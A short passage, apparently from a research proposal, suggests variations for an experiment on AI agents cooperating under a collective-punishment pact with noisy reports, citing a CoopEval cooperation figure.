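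Several variations would be easy to add. The agents could know the error rate or have to infer it. They could vote on the punishment beforehand, which would test whether they prefer a rule that doesn't single anyone out. They could be copies of one model or a mix of different models. In some groups they could carry out the punishment themselves, which would show whether they follow through or apologise and start again. Some groups should have no pact. Models in CoopEval achieved 0.59 of the value of cooperation through repeated play alone, and if they did about as well with noisy reports, a permanent collective punishment would leave them worse off than having no agreement.
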